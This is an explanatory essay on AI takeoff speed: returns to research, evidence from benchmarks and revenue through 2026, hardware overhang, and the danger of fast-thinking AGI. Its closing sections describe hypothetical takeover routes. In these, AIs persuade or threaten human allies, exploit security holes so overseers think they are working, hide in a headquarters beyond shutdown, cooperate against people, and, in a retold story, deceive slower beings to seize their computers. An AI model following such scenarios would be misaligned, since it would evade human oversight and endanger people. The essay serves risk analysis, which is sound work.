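Bostrom's ratio doesn't specify how fast the difficulty of improving AI will rise. The technologist Ramez Naam gave a simple case in which it rises too fast for an intelligence explosion. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its ability, and an AI is twice as capable as the team that built it. The AI can handle twice the difficulty the team could, so it can design a successor with √2, or about 1.41, times the team's ability. That successor is only about 70 percent as capable as the AI.

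Naam's arithmetic slightly underestimates the AI. If difficulty grows with the square of ability, as he assumes, a team of ability 1 could only have designed a mind of ability 1, so it must have spent four times the effort to reach 2. If the AI also spends four times the effort, its successor has an ability of 2.83 and the next reaches 3.36. Self-improvement then works, but ability levels off at 4, twice that of the first machine. If difficulty grew only in proportion to ability, each machine could design one twice as capable as itself, indefinitely.

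The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues that there is good reason to expect diminishing returns. Good ideas become harder to find in almost every field that economists have studied. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that weather forecasting, like chess, has improved only at a roughly steady rate while computing power has grown exponentially. AI research also has easy gains that can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

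The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to arguments of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He argues that an AI that runs into diminishing returns can use more computers or settle for an approximate answer, and that small advantages can have large effects. For example, a runner who is only 2 percent faster than everyone else can win most races. Gwern is right that diminishing returns won't keep AI harmless. But his argument shows only that AI could become powerful, and Naam and Thorstad could accept that and still expect the process to be slow.

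Economists try to measure the balance between growing ability and growing difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call it the returns to research effort, or *r*. They suppose that AI does all AI research, so better software means more or better researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, but fades if *r* is below 1 because difficulty outgrows ability. Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

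Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, calculate that with average values from those three areas, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and by then AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

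That would be very fast, but the evidence behind it is thin. For two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1, which would mean no explosion. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

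A shortage of computing power could also stop the loop, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They can in the main model, so an explosion remains possible, but not in a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Jobs that only humans can do pose a similar problem, because extra AI researchers are little help if they are all waiting for a person. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity ultimately grows at the rate at which effective compute rises or the rate at which the remaining human jobs stop being bottlenecks, whichever is slower.

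### The record up to October 2026

AI hasn't yet gone through a takeoff in the strict sense, so progress toward AGI so far is only a partial test of the case for a soft takeoff. Gradualists expect useful systems, steady improvement and growing revenue well before AGI, while a hard takeoff could come after a long period in which AI seemed unimportant.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. The best models' scores rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score climbed almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's September 2026 figures show it rising 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up once and has been steady since,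 which fits the gradualist view better than a loop in which each gain comes sooner than the last.

A straight line on this index still corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so 15 points a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute every year. Yudkowsky has long warned that progress can look smooth on one measure and sudden on the measures people care about. If a system's IQ tripled every year, people might hardly notice the rise from 5 to 15, but the later rise from 66 to 200 would seem sudden.

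METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model succeeds only half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon and bases it on how long the task takes skilled people, not the model. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

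Chan and colleagues report that these horizons doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. METR has since corrected some of its recent values downwards, and later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. That is still an acceleration, and it is better evidence for the hard-takeoff side than anything in Epoch's index. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that ceiling in spring 2026, so this measure can't show whether the acceleration has continued.

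Scores on a single test can rise abruptly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The test puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day when it used software that OpenAI had designed to help it manage its memory, so the result depends partly on the software used with the model.

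Epoch's broader index rose at roughly its usual pace during the same months when ARC-AGI-3 results alone might have suggested that takeoff was under way. A test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in half a year as models pass through its range of difficulty, even when their general ability rises steadily.

Christiano also argued that general-purpose AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive if takeoff is soft, but might earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year if takeoff is hard. He considers a hard takeoff equally likely to begin within each factor of ten in that range, so each one that revenue passes without explosive growth is evidence against a hard takeoff. If revenue reaches $100 billion without explosive growth, four of the six factors of ten are ruled out, and this evidence favours a soft takeoff by three to one.

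Revenue is now around that level. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), cited unnamed sources for its figure of nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. When Christiano made the argument, he expected AI systems of this kind to earn about $1 billion in 2023. By his reasoning, someone who started with even odds should now put the probability of a soft takeoff at about 75 percent.

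His test of world output is much further from a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which is on the borderline in the table above. But revenue is only part of the value AI produces, and at that rate it would take more than six years to grow from $100 billion to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. The wider effects are small so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

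### How much AI speeds up AI research

A hard takeoff through recursive self-improvement should show up first inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second measure, but generous ratings alone are unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

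AI can do more of the work without speeding up progress by the same amount. If AI writes code ten times faster but people still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish, the whole project may speed up only a little. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. Its *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already accelerating the company's development work, but that full recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable.

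Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the effect would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first number plays the same role as *r*. They set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the 6.5 from Epoch's index. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

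To see how close AI is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude gave them no benefit at the start of the period, their productivity rose by 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range.

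This is the best evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started, but it is far from conclusive. Nine percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have been worth much more than the first. The threshold also depends on the return to research. If that were 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the engineers' fourfold gain would exceed it. The two studies count research effort differently, so this shows only how sensitive the answer is to the return. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but they rely on the same calculation, so their agreement adds little evidence.

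An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving much at medicine or management. It might also speed up one part of AI research until the parts it can't help with limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In its first few months, a growth spurt would be hard to distinguish from the start of an intelligence explosion.

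A steady line on Epoch's index in late 2026 can't show that AI self-improvement is still too weak to build on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a chain of development cycles, in which improvements carry over to the next system to varying degrees. Once the carry-over outweighs the rising difficulty of research, improvements start to build on one another, but the speed-up may be too small to see at first. Fast progress can also happen without this, simply because companies are buying more chips.

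### Evidence about a different kind of AI

Nearly all of these measurements describe large language models and systems built around them. Byrnes predicts a hard takeoff from a different kind of AI that nobody has built yet, so smooth progress in language models doesn't refute him. In an exchange with Christiano about revenue, he compared his position to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium but is no less sound for that. He said his belief in a fast takeoff likewise gave him no basis for predicting how much money other kinds of AI would make first, and that Christiano was wrong to assign him a prediction from $10 million to $10 trillion.

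Christiano replied that this argument holds only up to a point, because if language models transform the world before brain-like AGI arrives, the world will already have gone through a soft takeoff and the later discovery will matter less. To claim that a hard takeoff will still matter most, Byrnes has to expect language models to level off first. At the time, he thought they would mainly assist skilled people rather than replace them. Christiano asked why they should stop at $1 trillion a year rather than $10 trillion, and Byrnes had no precise answer.

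The results on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence on this than revenue, because Byrnes's main doubt is whether language models can work out things that nobody has taught them. Astra's score suggests that systems built on them can do some of that, at least within a short game. It is much weaker evidence that these systems could keep learning for years, as a person does in a new profession. If they founded and ran large companies without human help, Byrnes would clearly have been wrong about them. Steady progress short of that is compatible with both his view and Christiano's.

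## The case that an early takeoff would be softer and safer

If AGI depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, as Byrnes believes, then the date of the discovery also matters, because companies keep making chips while researchers look for it. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that a late takeoff is therefore likely to be harder than an early one.

### Hardware first or software first

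*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast by several AI researchers that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that somebody would write the software for human-level AI within another twenty years. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually object that having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it.

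Sandberg took the objection seriously in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the argument. He noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had improved far less. Better hardware had helped with chess and computer vision, though better software often brought larger jumps. He suspected that the missing insights have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

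The argument asks what happens after AGI arrives, depending on whether hardware or software held it up:

1. An AGI can do more with more hardware. Its developers can run it faster, run more copies or build a larger version.
2. If hardware is what holds AGI up, somebody will build it as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The first AGI then takes up nearly all the computing power its makers can pay for.
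3. They have little left over for a second copy, so further growth has to wait for more or better chips.
4. If software is what holds AGI up, computers become powerful enough and then keep improving while researchers search for the right program. This creates a hardware overhang.
5. When somebody finds the program, they can copy it or speed it up at once.

Sandberg concluded that people optimistic about software should expect an early takeoff that at first grows only as fast as hardware does, while pessimists should expect a late, very sharp one. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth takeoff, although a long stall in chip-making would presumably allow one.

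He thought a late, sharp takeoff would be especially dangerous. After decades of disappointing results, few people would have prepared for a breakthrough, and the advantage of being first would tempt developers to neglect safety. He suggested trying to solve the software problem sooner, deliberately slowing hardware progress, or working towards brain emulation, which might depend more on hardware than on new ideas. He admitted that each has problems. Emulation, for example, could stall on the neuroscience and build up its own overhang.

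### Ten copies or ten million

Suppose the same AGI program, needing the same computing power, could arrive either early or late. If it arrives early, its developers can get enough hardware to run ten copies at human speed, compared with ten million if it arrives late.

At a company with a thousand researchers, ten more would increase the staff by 1 percent. The late world could run ten million copies of the program on the first day, while the early world would take about 40 years to reach that number if the program stayed the same and hardware capacity doubled every two years.

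Developers can also trade copies for speed. If the chips allow it, the total stays the same:

number of copies × speed of each copy = total thinking capacity

| Speed of each copy | Early world | Late world |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 copies | 10 million copies |
| 10 times human speed | 1 copy | 1 million copies |
| 100 times human speed | Not enough hardware | 100,000 copies |
| 1,000 times human speed | Not enough hardware | 10,000 copies |

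Every row in the late world gives the same throughput, but only faster copies help with work that can't be divided. If a problem of that kind would take one good researcher ten years, ten million copies at human speed would still need ten years, while a hundred thousand copies at 100 times human speed would need about five weeks. If AI research is a series of insights that have to come in order, a surplus spent only on more copies may achieve much less than you would expect from its size. How much of the surplus can go into speed depends on how well many chips can share the work of a single chain of thought.

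### From a forecast to a strategy

Many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination, partly because of the overhang argument. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders who don't fully accept that view set out the best case they could find for it. They concede that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, since people would have just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. The case they present is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

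Besides hardware, they thought companies could coordinate more easily in 2023 than later, because only a handful, all Western, were at the frontier, and most took the risks seriously. Some of that advantage has already gone. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) cites the leading Chinese labs as an example of developers that are globally competitive despite having less hardware.

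The case also depends on a month during takeoff being worth more than a month before it. This is plausible because safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems and perhaps use each generation to help make the next one safe. Governments might also get more done during takeoff, since they often regulate only after a problem has appeared. On this view, a ban on large training runs could backfire because chips would pile up during the ban.

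One commenter on the essay guessed that a pause would add six months before takeoff but remove three months during it. If so, the pause would do more harm than good whenever a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thought that, for safety research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it. Neither had much evidence for these numbers.

A third commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies can bring AGI forward, but how fast things move after that depends mostly on the technology. Someone else accepted this and still favoured acceleration, using the following invented chances of survival:

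| Possible world | If companies accelerate | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and safety is hard | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter a lot and safety is merely tricky | 50% | 5% |
| Average, if the two worlds are equally likely | 25% | 3% |

Almost all of the advantage comes from assuming that acceleration raises the odds from 5 to 50 percent in the second world, which is what the two sides disagree about.

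OpenAI's conduct made the strategy harder to defend. In early 2024 news outlets reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. If the reason to hurry is that spare hardware is dangerous, making far more hardware defeats the purpose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think Altman's later chip-building showed that the argument had been an excuse.

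One possible defence is that if companies use every new chip immediately, no surplus builds up and people can learn from the gradually stronger systems that result. But chips already in use can still be part of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term to include hardware that developers can divert from other uses, so a data centre used to recommend videos would count.

### How an early AGI could still find spare hardware

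Byrnes thinks it is too late to avoid an overhang by building AGI sooner. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 percent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-speed AGI with the scientific ability of John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years improving the algorithm. In that case, the world already had enough hardware to run a huge number of AGIs.

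One reply is that the first AGI would be much less efficient and might barely run on the world's largest cluster. Byrnes doubts this because researchers do far more of their experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might find the crucial algorithm and develop it on whatever machines it had. Even if the first version needed a giant cluster, people would still have to deal with the efficient versions that came after it.

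Shulman and Sandberg's argument also assumes that the hurdle for an AGI's makers is getting enough hardware to run it. But with today's methods, training a model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as running the model. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Afterward, the same cluster could in principle generate about five million tokens a second. If human speed is ten tokens a second, that is enough for half a million copies. Real clusters would run fewer, because generating text usually uses the chips less efficiently.

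devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, puts the number of copies in the millions for an AGI built like a language model. So developers could spend everything they had on building the first AGI and still have a large surplus the day after they finished. This is a serious problem for the claim that early means soft, since it applies even when hardware was the limit all along.

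Better software could create another surplus after AGI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI should have plenty of room to become more efficient. An AGI that at first needed a large share of the world's chips might find algorithms that let a thousand smarter and much faster AIs run on those same chips.

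Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar case, noting that factories don't limit improvements that run on existing chips. Chips could still limit the experiments that researchers need, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues there is a good chance this won't slow a software-driven takeoff until its late stages. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and considerably more capable. For example, 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed would become 30 million at 120 times human speed.

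Software improvement therefore complicates the case that an early takeoff would be softer. Someone who expects AGI soon because good algorithms are easy to find should probably expect AGI to find more of them easily. But *Taboo compute overhang* argues that shorter timelines leave less room for algorithmic improvement. One possible reason is that an AGI built while hardware is scarce would have to use it efficiently from the start.

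That reasoning holds only if AGI comes early because of better algorithms. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* considers what happens if companies spend more instead. In the model, takeoff begins when investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency add up to a fixed level of capability. A company that spends more reaches that level with worse software, which leaves more improvements for the AI to find. A bigger training run also leaves the company with a bigger cluster, which can run more AI researchers to look for those improvements.

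When investment builds up three times as fast before takeoff, the top speed of takeoff in the model more than doubles. Without the effect of the leftover training cluster, the top speed rises by only about a tenth. The author had expected early investment to make takeoff softer, and found a similar pattern when raising investment in Davidson's model.

These results show how the effects could fit together, but not how large they are, because the author chose several of the numbers arbitrarily. One commenter also pointed out that the model leaves out a benefit of spending early. World production of AI chips keeps growing, so a company that waits to increase its spending will be able to buy more chips at once. Still, the model shows why it matters how AGI arrives early. Better algorithms may soften a takeoff, while larger budgets may make it harder.

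### The time given up

Even if hurrying makes takeoff slower, it leaves fewer years before takeoff begins. Suppose hurrying would bring AGI in 2028, followed by a five-year takeoff, while waiting would bring it in 2045, followed by a one-year takeoff. Hurrying would make takeoff four years longer, but superintelligence would arrive 13 years sooner.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what safety research needs. If it mostly needs powerful systems to study, the extra years during takeoff could be very valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares think it mostly needs time. In their view, developers grow AIs rather than design them, nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its makers want, and growing more AIs sooner won't help. They also think much of the work has to happen in sequence, as Sandberg thought AI research did. If he was right and safety research is similar,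 a sudden rush of money and staff during takeoff couldn't make up for the lost years.

In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Gopal Sarma (2017) disputes the assumption that a soft takeoff would be less disruptive than a hard one. He distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff and argues that a much more intelligent system would also act with more information, insight and skill. He concludes that a hard takeoff would cause less disruption if developers designed the system correctly.

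This argument has some merit, since a mediocre AI might put a port's workers out of a job without anyone having planned what they would do next, whereas a benevolent superintelligence could plan the whole change and carry it out gradually. But Sarma assumes that the system has the right values and keeps them while it rewrites itself. People want a soft takeoff mainly because they might get this wrong and need time to correct it, as Sarma acknowledges. His argument is about what would happen if the safety problem were already solved, so it gives no reason to hurry before then.

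### Would AGI now still be early?

In the overhang argument, a takeoff is "early" if it happens before much computing hardware has been built, whatever the date. Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its peak computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. It estimates that Nvidia alone sold roughly 3 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to the middle of 2024. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all chipmakers together had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

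The five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total about 6 million, which leaves about 10 million running elsewhere.

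The number of AGIs this hardware could run depends on how much computing power each one needs, and estimates differ widely. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ would be more than enough for a mature human-speed AGI. He also cites a median forecast of 3 × 10¹⁷ from the prediction site Metaculus, for AGI five years after its first demonstration. In an extreme case, one copy might need a whole data centre of 300,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the largest that Epoch records for June 2025.

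| Hardware needed for one human-speed copy | Copies that 16 million H100-equivalents could run |
|---|---|
| A data centre of 300,000 H100-equivalents | About 50 |
| 150 H100-equivalents (Metaculus median) | About 100,000 |
| One-twentieth of an H100 (Byrnes) | About 320 million |

The top row is the only one in which AGI would arrive early in the sense that Shulman and Sandberg's argument requires. That row looks unlikely for any AGI built on current language models. OpenAI served around a billion users in 2025 with roughly half of its computing power, so one copy of an AGI would have to need vastly more of it than today's systems do to occupy a whole data centre. On the Metaculus figure, OpenAI's chips alone could run about 12,000 copies. Even an AGI that arrived as soon as late 2026 would probably come with a considerable overhang.

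The overhang would still be smaller than it would be a few years later. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the amount added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the stock kept tripling every year, a two-year delay would give AGI nine times as much hardware. Growth this fast also weakens the idea that a takeoff limited by hardware would be gentle. At that rate, ten copies in the example's early world would become ten million in less than 13 years instead of 40.

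A later AGI might have less room to expand in one respect, because its developer might already be using most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and their share grew by a third every year, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years. A company with that much couldn't suddenly rent many more chips. It would have to wait for factories to make them, as Shulman and Sandberg expected an early AGI would. But it could still switch chips from serving customers to running more AGIs.

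## The case that a fast-thinking AGI is dangerous even in a soft takeoff

The extra years that a soft takeoff gives people would be worth far more to an AGI that thinks much faster than they do. Some writers conclude that such an AGI could be dangerous even if its abilities improved slowly or not at all. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is possible to build an AGI of roughly human ability.
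2. That AGI can run much faster than a human thinks.
3. Its aims may conflict with ours.
4. In a conflict, a side with far more thinking time per day can out-plan the other.
5. So the AGI could be dangerous without any rapid self-improvement.

The arguments for a hard takeoff also depend on the first premise, and whether chips allow the second is an engineering question. The fourth premise is more distinctive. In the discussion of *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, a post by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, one commenter defended the fourth premise with an analogy to a war, or a rivalry between two firms, in which one side gets only four days a year but has a very secure room to plan in. The commenter didn't think the room would help much.

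The analogy slightly overstates the slow side's disadvantage, because it gives that side only four days a year to act as well as to think. People facing a fast AGI could act every day of the year, and the AGI's lorries would be no faster than theirs. The AGI's advantage would be more time to plan between moves.

### A subjective year in 32 seconds

The amount of extra planning time depends heavily on the speed-up.

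| Speed-up | Wall-clock time per subjective year | Subjective time in an eight-hour night | Subjective wait while a person speaks for five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 3.3 days | 50 seconds |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 33 days | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 11 months | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 9 years | 14 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 913 years | 58 days |

These figures count every hour of the day, but people work only some of those hours. If a team goes home for the night and leaves an AGI running at 100 times human speed, it does 800 hours of thinking in eight hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks to do that much.

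Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom on the higher speeds. A human-like mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times faster, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom writes that to the 10,000-fold mind, a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to fall, during which the mind could order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

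Several hours is too long an estimate for the cup's fall. A cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which is 75 subjective minutes for a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. The mind would still have plenty of time to order a replacement, but a two-day delivery would take 55 subjective years.

### Too fast for its own computer

A thought experiment from around 2010 is about what a mind a million times faster than ours would do. Engineers copy the circuits of the human cortex using about 10¹⁴ memristors, electronic components that, like the brain's connections, store and process information in the same place. They raise the mind in a simulated childhood, and it later learns what it is and that it can speed up a millionfold.

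A mind sped up a million times would find every other machine a million times slower by comparison. A gigahertz workstation would perform a thousand steps per subjective second, and a small program that takes half a minute to compile would take a subjective year. The mind's simulated room would be dark, because no graphics chip can draw 60 million frames a second. Designing a better processor on such equipment would be close to hopeless.

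Escaping onto the internet wouldn't help the AGI much either. It might spend hundreds of subjective years writing and testing the software, and end up with one copy of itself that runs across thousands of graphics chips and thinks at human speed.

A gigabit internet connection would still deliver text at about 125 characters per subjective second, roughly five times as fast as most people read. The mind could study psychology, linguistics, marketing and the history of religion before it started writing. Even at one book per subjective year, it would finish a book every 32 seconds, or a million a year. No single message persuades everyone, but for each person there may be one that would, and the mind would have time to look for it. Single books by people thinking at normal speed have helped to found religions and empires. The mind would therefore gain most by persuading people, who already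 have hands, money and computers.

Human reading speed limits this plan. If someone takes five hours to read the first book, the mind can write about 570 more before it learns what that person thought of it. The mind would have to learn about people mostly from what they had already written, or test its messages on many readers at once.

Slow computers would also limit a fast-thinking AGI's programming less than it first appears. Anyone able to build such a mind could presumably also build very large parallel computers, and a programmer with thousands of subjective years could learn to use them well. The AGI could also use many slow workstations at once, each for a separate part of the same project.

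At lower speeds the problem mostly disappears. To an AGI running 100 times faster than a human, a 3-gigahertz processor would seem as slow as a 30-megahertz one seems to a person. Desktop computers ran at about that speed in the early 1990s, and programmers wrote a lot of software on them. An AGI at that speed could write both code and persuasive letters, so the thought experiment's choice between them arises only at extreme speeds.

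### Seen from the slow side

In Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, humans are the fast minds. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that reaches Earth at one bit per second. The pattern stops after a month and a half, or about four million bits, and the next batch comes ten years later. Each batch is one frame of a video. The senders are slow, rather dim aliens, and our universe is a simulation on their computer.

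Physicists use the decades between frames to work out the laws of the aliens' world. Over millions of years, humanity studies the aliens' psychology, pretends to be stupid, and persuades them to grant it access to their internet. It then breaks into their computers, orders their equivalent of proteins from laboratories, and pays an unsuspecting stranger to mix the vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. By then, the aliens have been talking to humanity for three days, which for humanity has been half a billion years.

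Those figures imply a speed-up of about 60 billion times, tens of thousands of times greater than the largest in the table. The humans are also much cleverer than the aliens, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Yudkowsky stated a different moral, that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the evidence he had. Rational Animations turned the story into a film, *That Alien Message* (2024). In a discussion of *That Alien Message*, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that it was a poor analogy for AI risk, but he still found it a fairly reasonable way to see why very superhuman AIs with the wrong aims would threaten human survival.

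One feature of the story still applies to slower minds. Every pause the aliens impose gives humanity more time to prepare, even though the aliens control the whole exchange and probably feel safe because it goes at their pace.

After about 12 years of explaining AI risk, Critch had noticed that when he told people one story of how AI might go wrong, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion video in which people look almost as still as a photograph, and asking them to picture AI systems all over the world thinking ten million times faster than humans. In one year, those systems would have ten million subjective years, and the people around them would seem to move roughly as much as plants do.

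He had tried the argument on around 30 people, half of them with the video. Everyone seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who saw the video spent longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. This informally tests how well the comparison holds people's attention, but not whether it is accurate.

The factor of ten million seems to come from dividing a chip's billion cycles a second by the hundred or so times a second that a brain cell can fire. Several commenters thought no AGI would run that fast. One preferred a factor of 100 and thought the argument would mostly still hold. The film supports this, because it slows people down only about 26 times, by another commenter's calculation from the camera's frame rate, and they already look like statues. A mind running 26 times faster than a person would experience a year in two weeks.

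Critch also spoke of AI *acting* ten million times faster, which is a much bigger claim, because a drone flies no faster after an AGI takes it over. His defenders replied that a fast AGI could use its speed to do many things at once. At 1,000 times human speed, it could in principle hold a thousand phone conversations and give each as much thought as a person gives to one. It could do a thousand remote jobs under different names, use the wages to set up companies, and hire people for anything that needed a body. Other commenters thought that a plan relying on so many people could fail at many points.

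### Greater numbers and head starts

Holden Karnofsky relies on numbers rather than speed in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes AIs no more capable than skilled people, with no superintelligence at all, and asks how many there would be. On his figures, training the first one takes 10³⁰ operations, and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

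The computation used to train one AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. If the chips allowed it, developers could instead run three million copies at 100 times human speed. Karnofsky regards this as a starting point, since the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

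The obvious response is to switch off the servers, and Cold Takes argues that the AIs would therefore need a kind of headquarters where people couldn't do this. They might persuade or threaten human allies into renting property and servers for them. Or they might exploit security holes at the company that runs them, so that its staff believed millions of AIs were hard at work when they were doing something else. From such a headquarters, they could make money, develop weapons and recruit more people. Karnofsky describes these examples as speculative. He also says that running only a few AGIs might not be safer, because any that escaped could find spare computers everywhere.

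A soft takeoff would also give many companies and governments their own AGIs, which could think just as fast on the defenders' behalf. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between AI owners wouldn't help if the AIs cooperated against people, which he assumes for the sake of argument. The fourth premise compares a fast AGI with people thinking without AI help, so it would lose much of its force if AGIs from different developers had different aims, or if most of them reliably worked for their owners.

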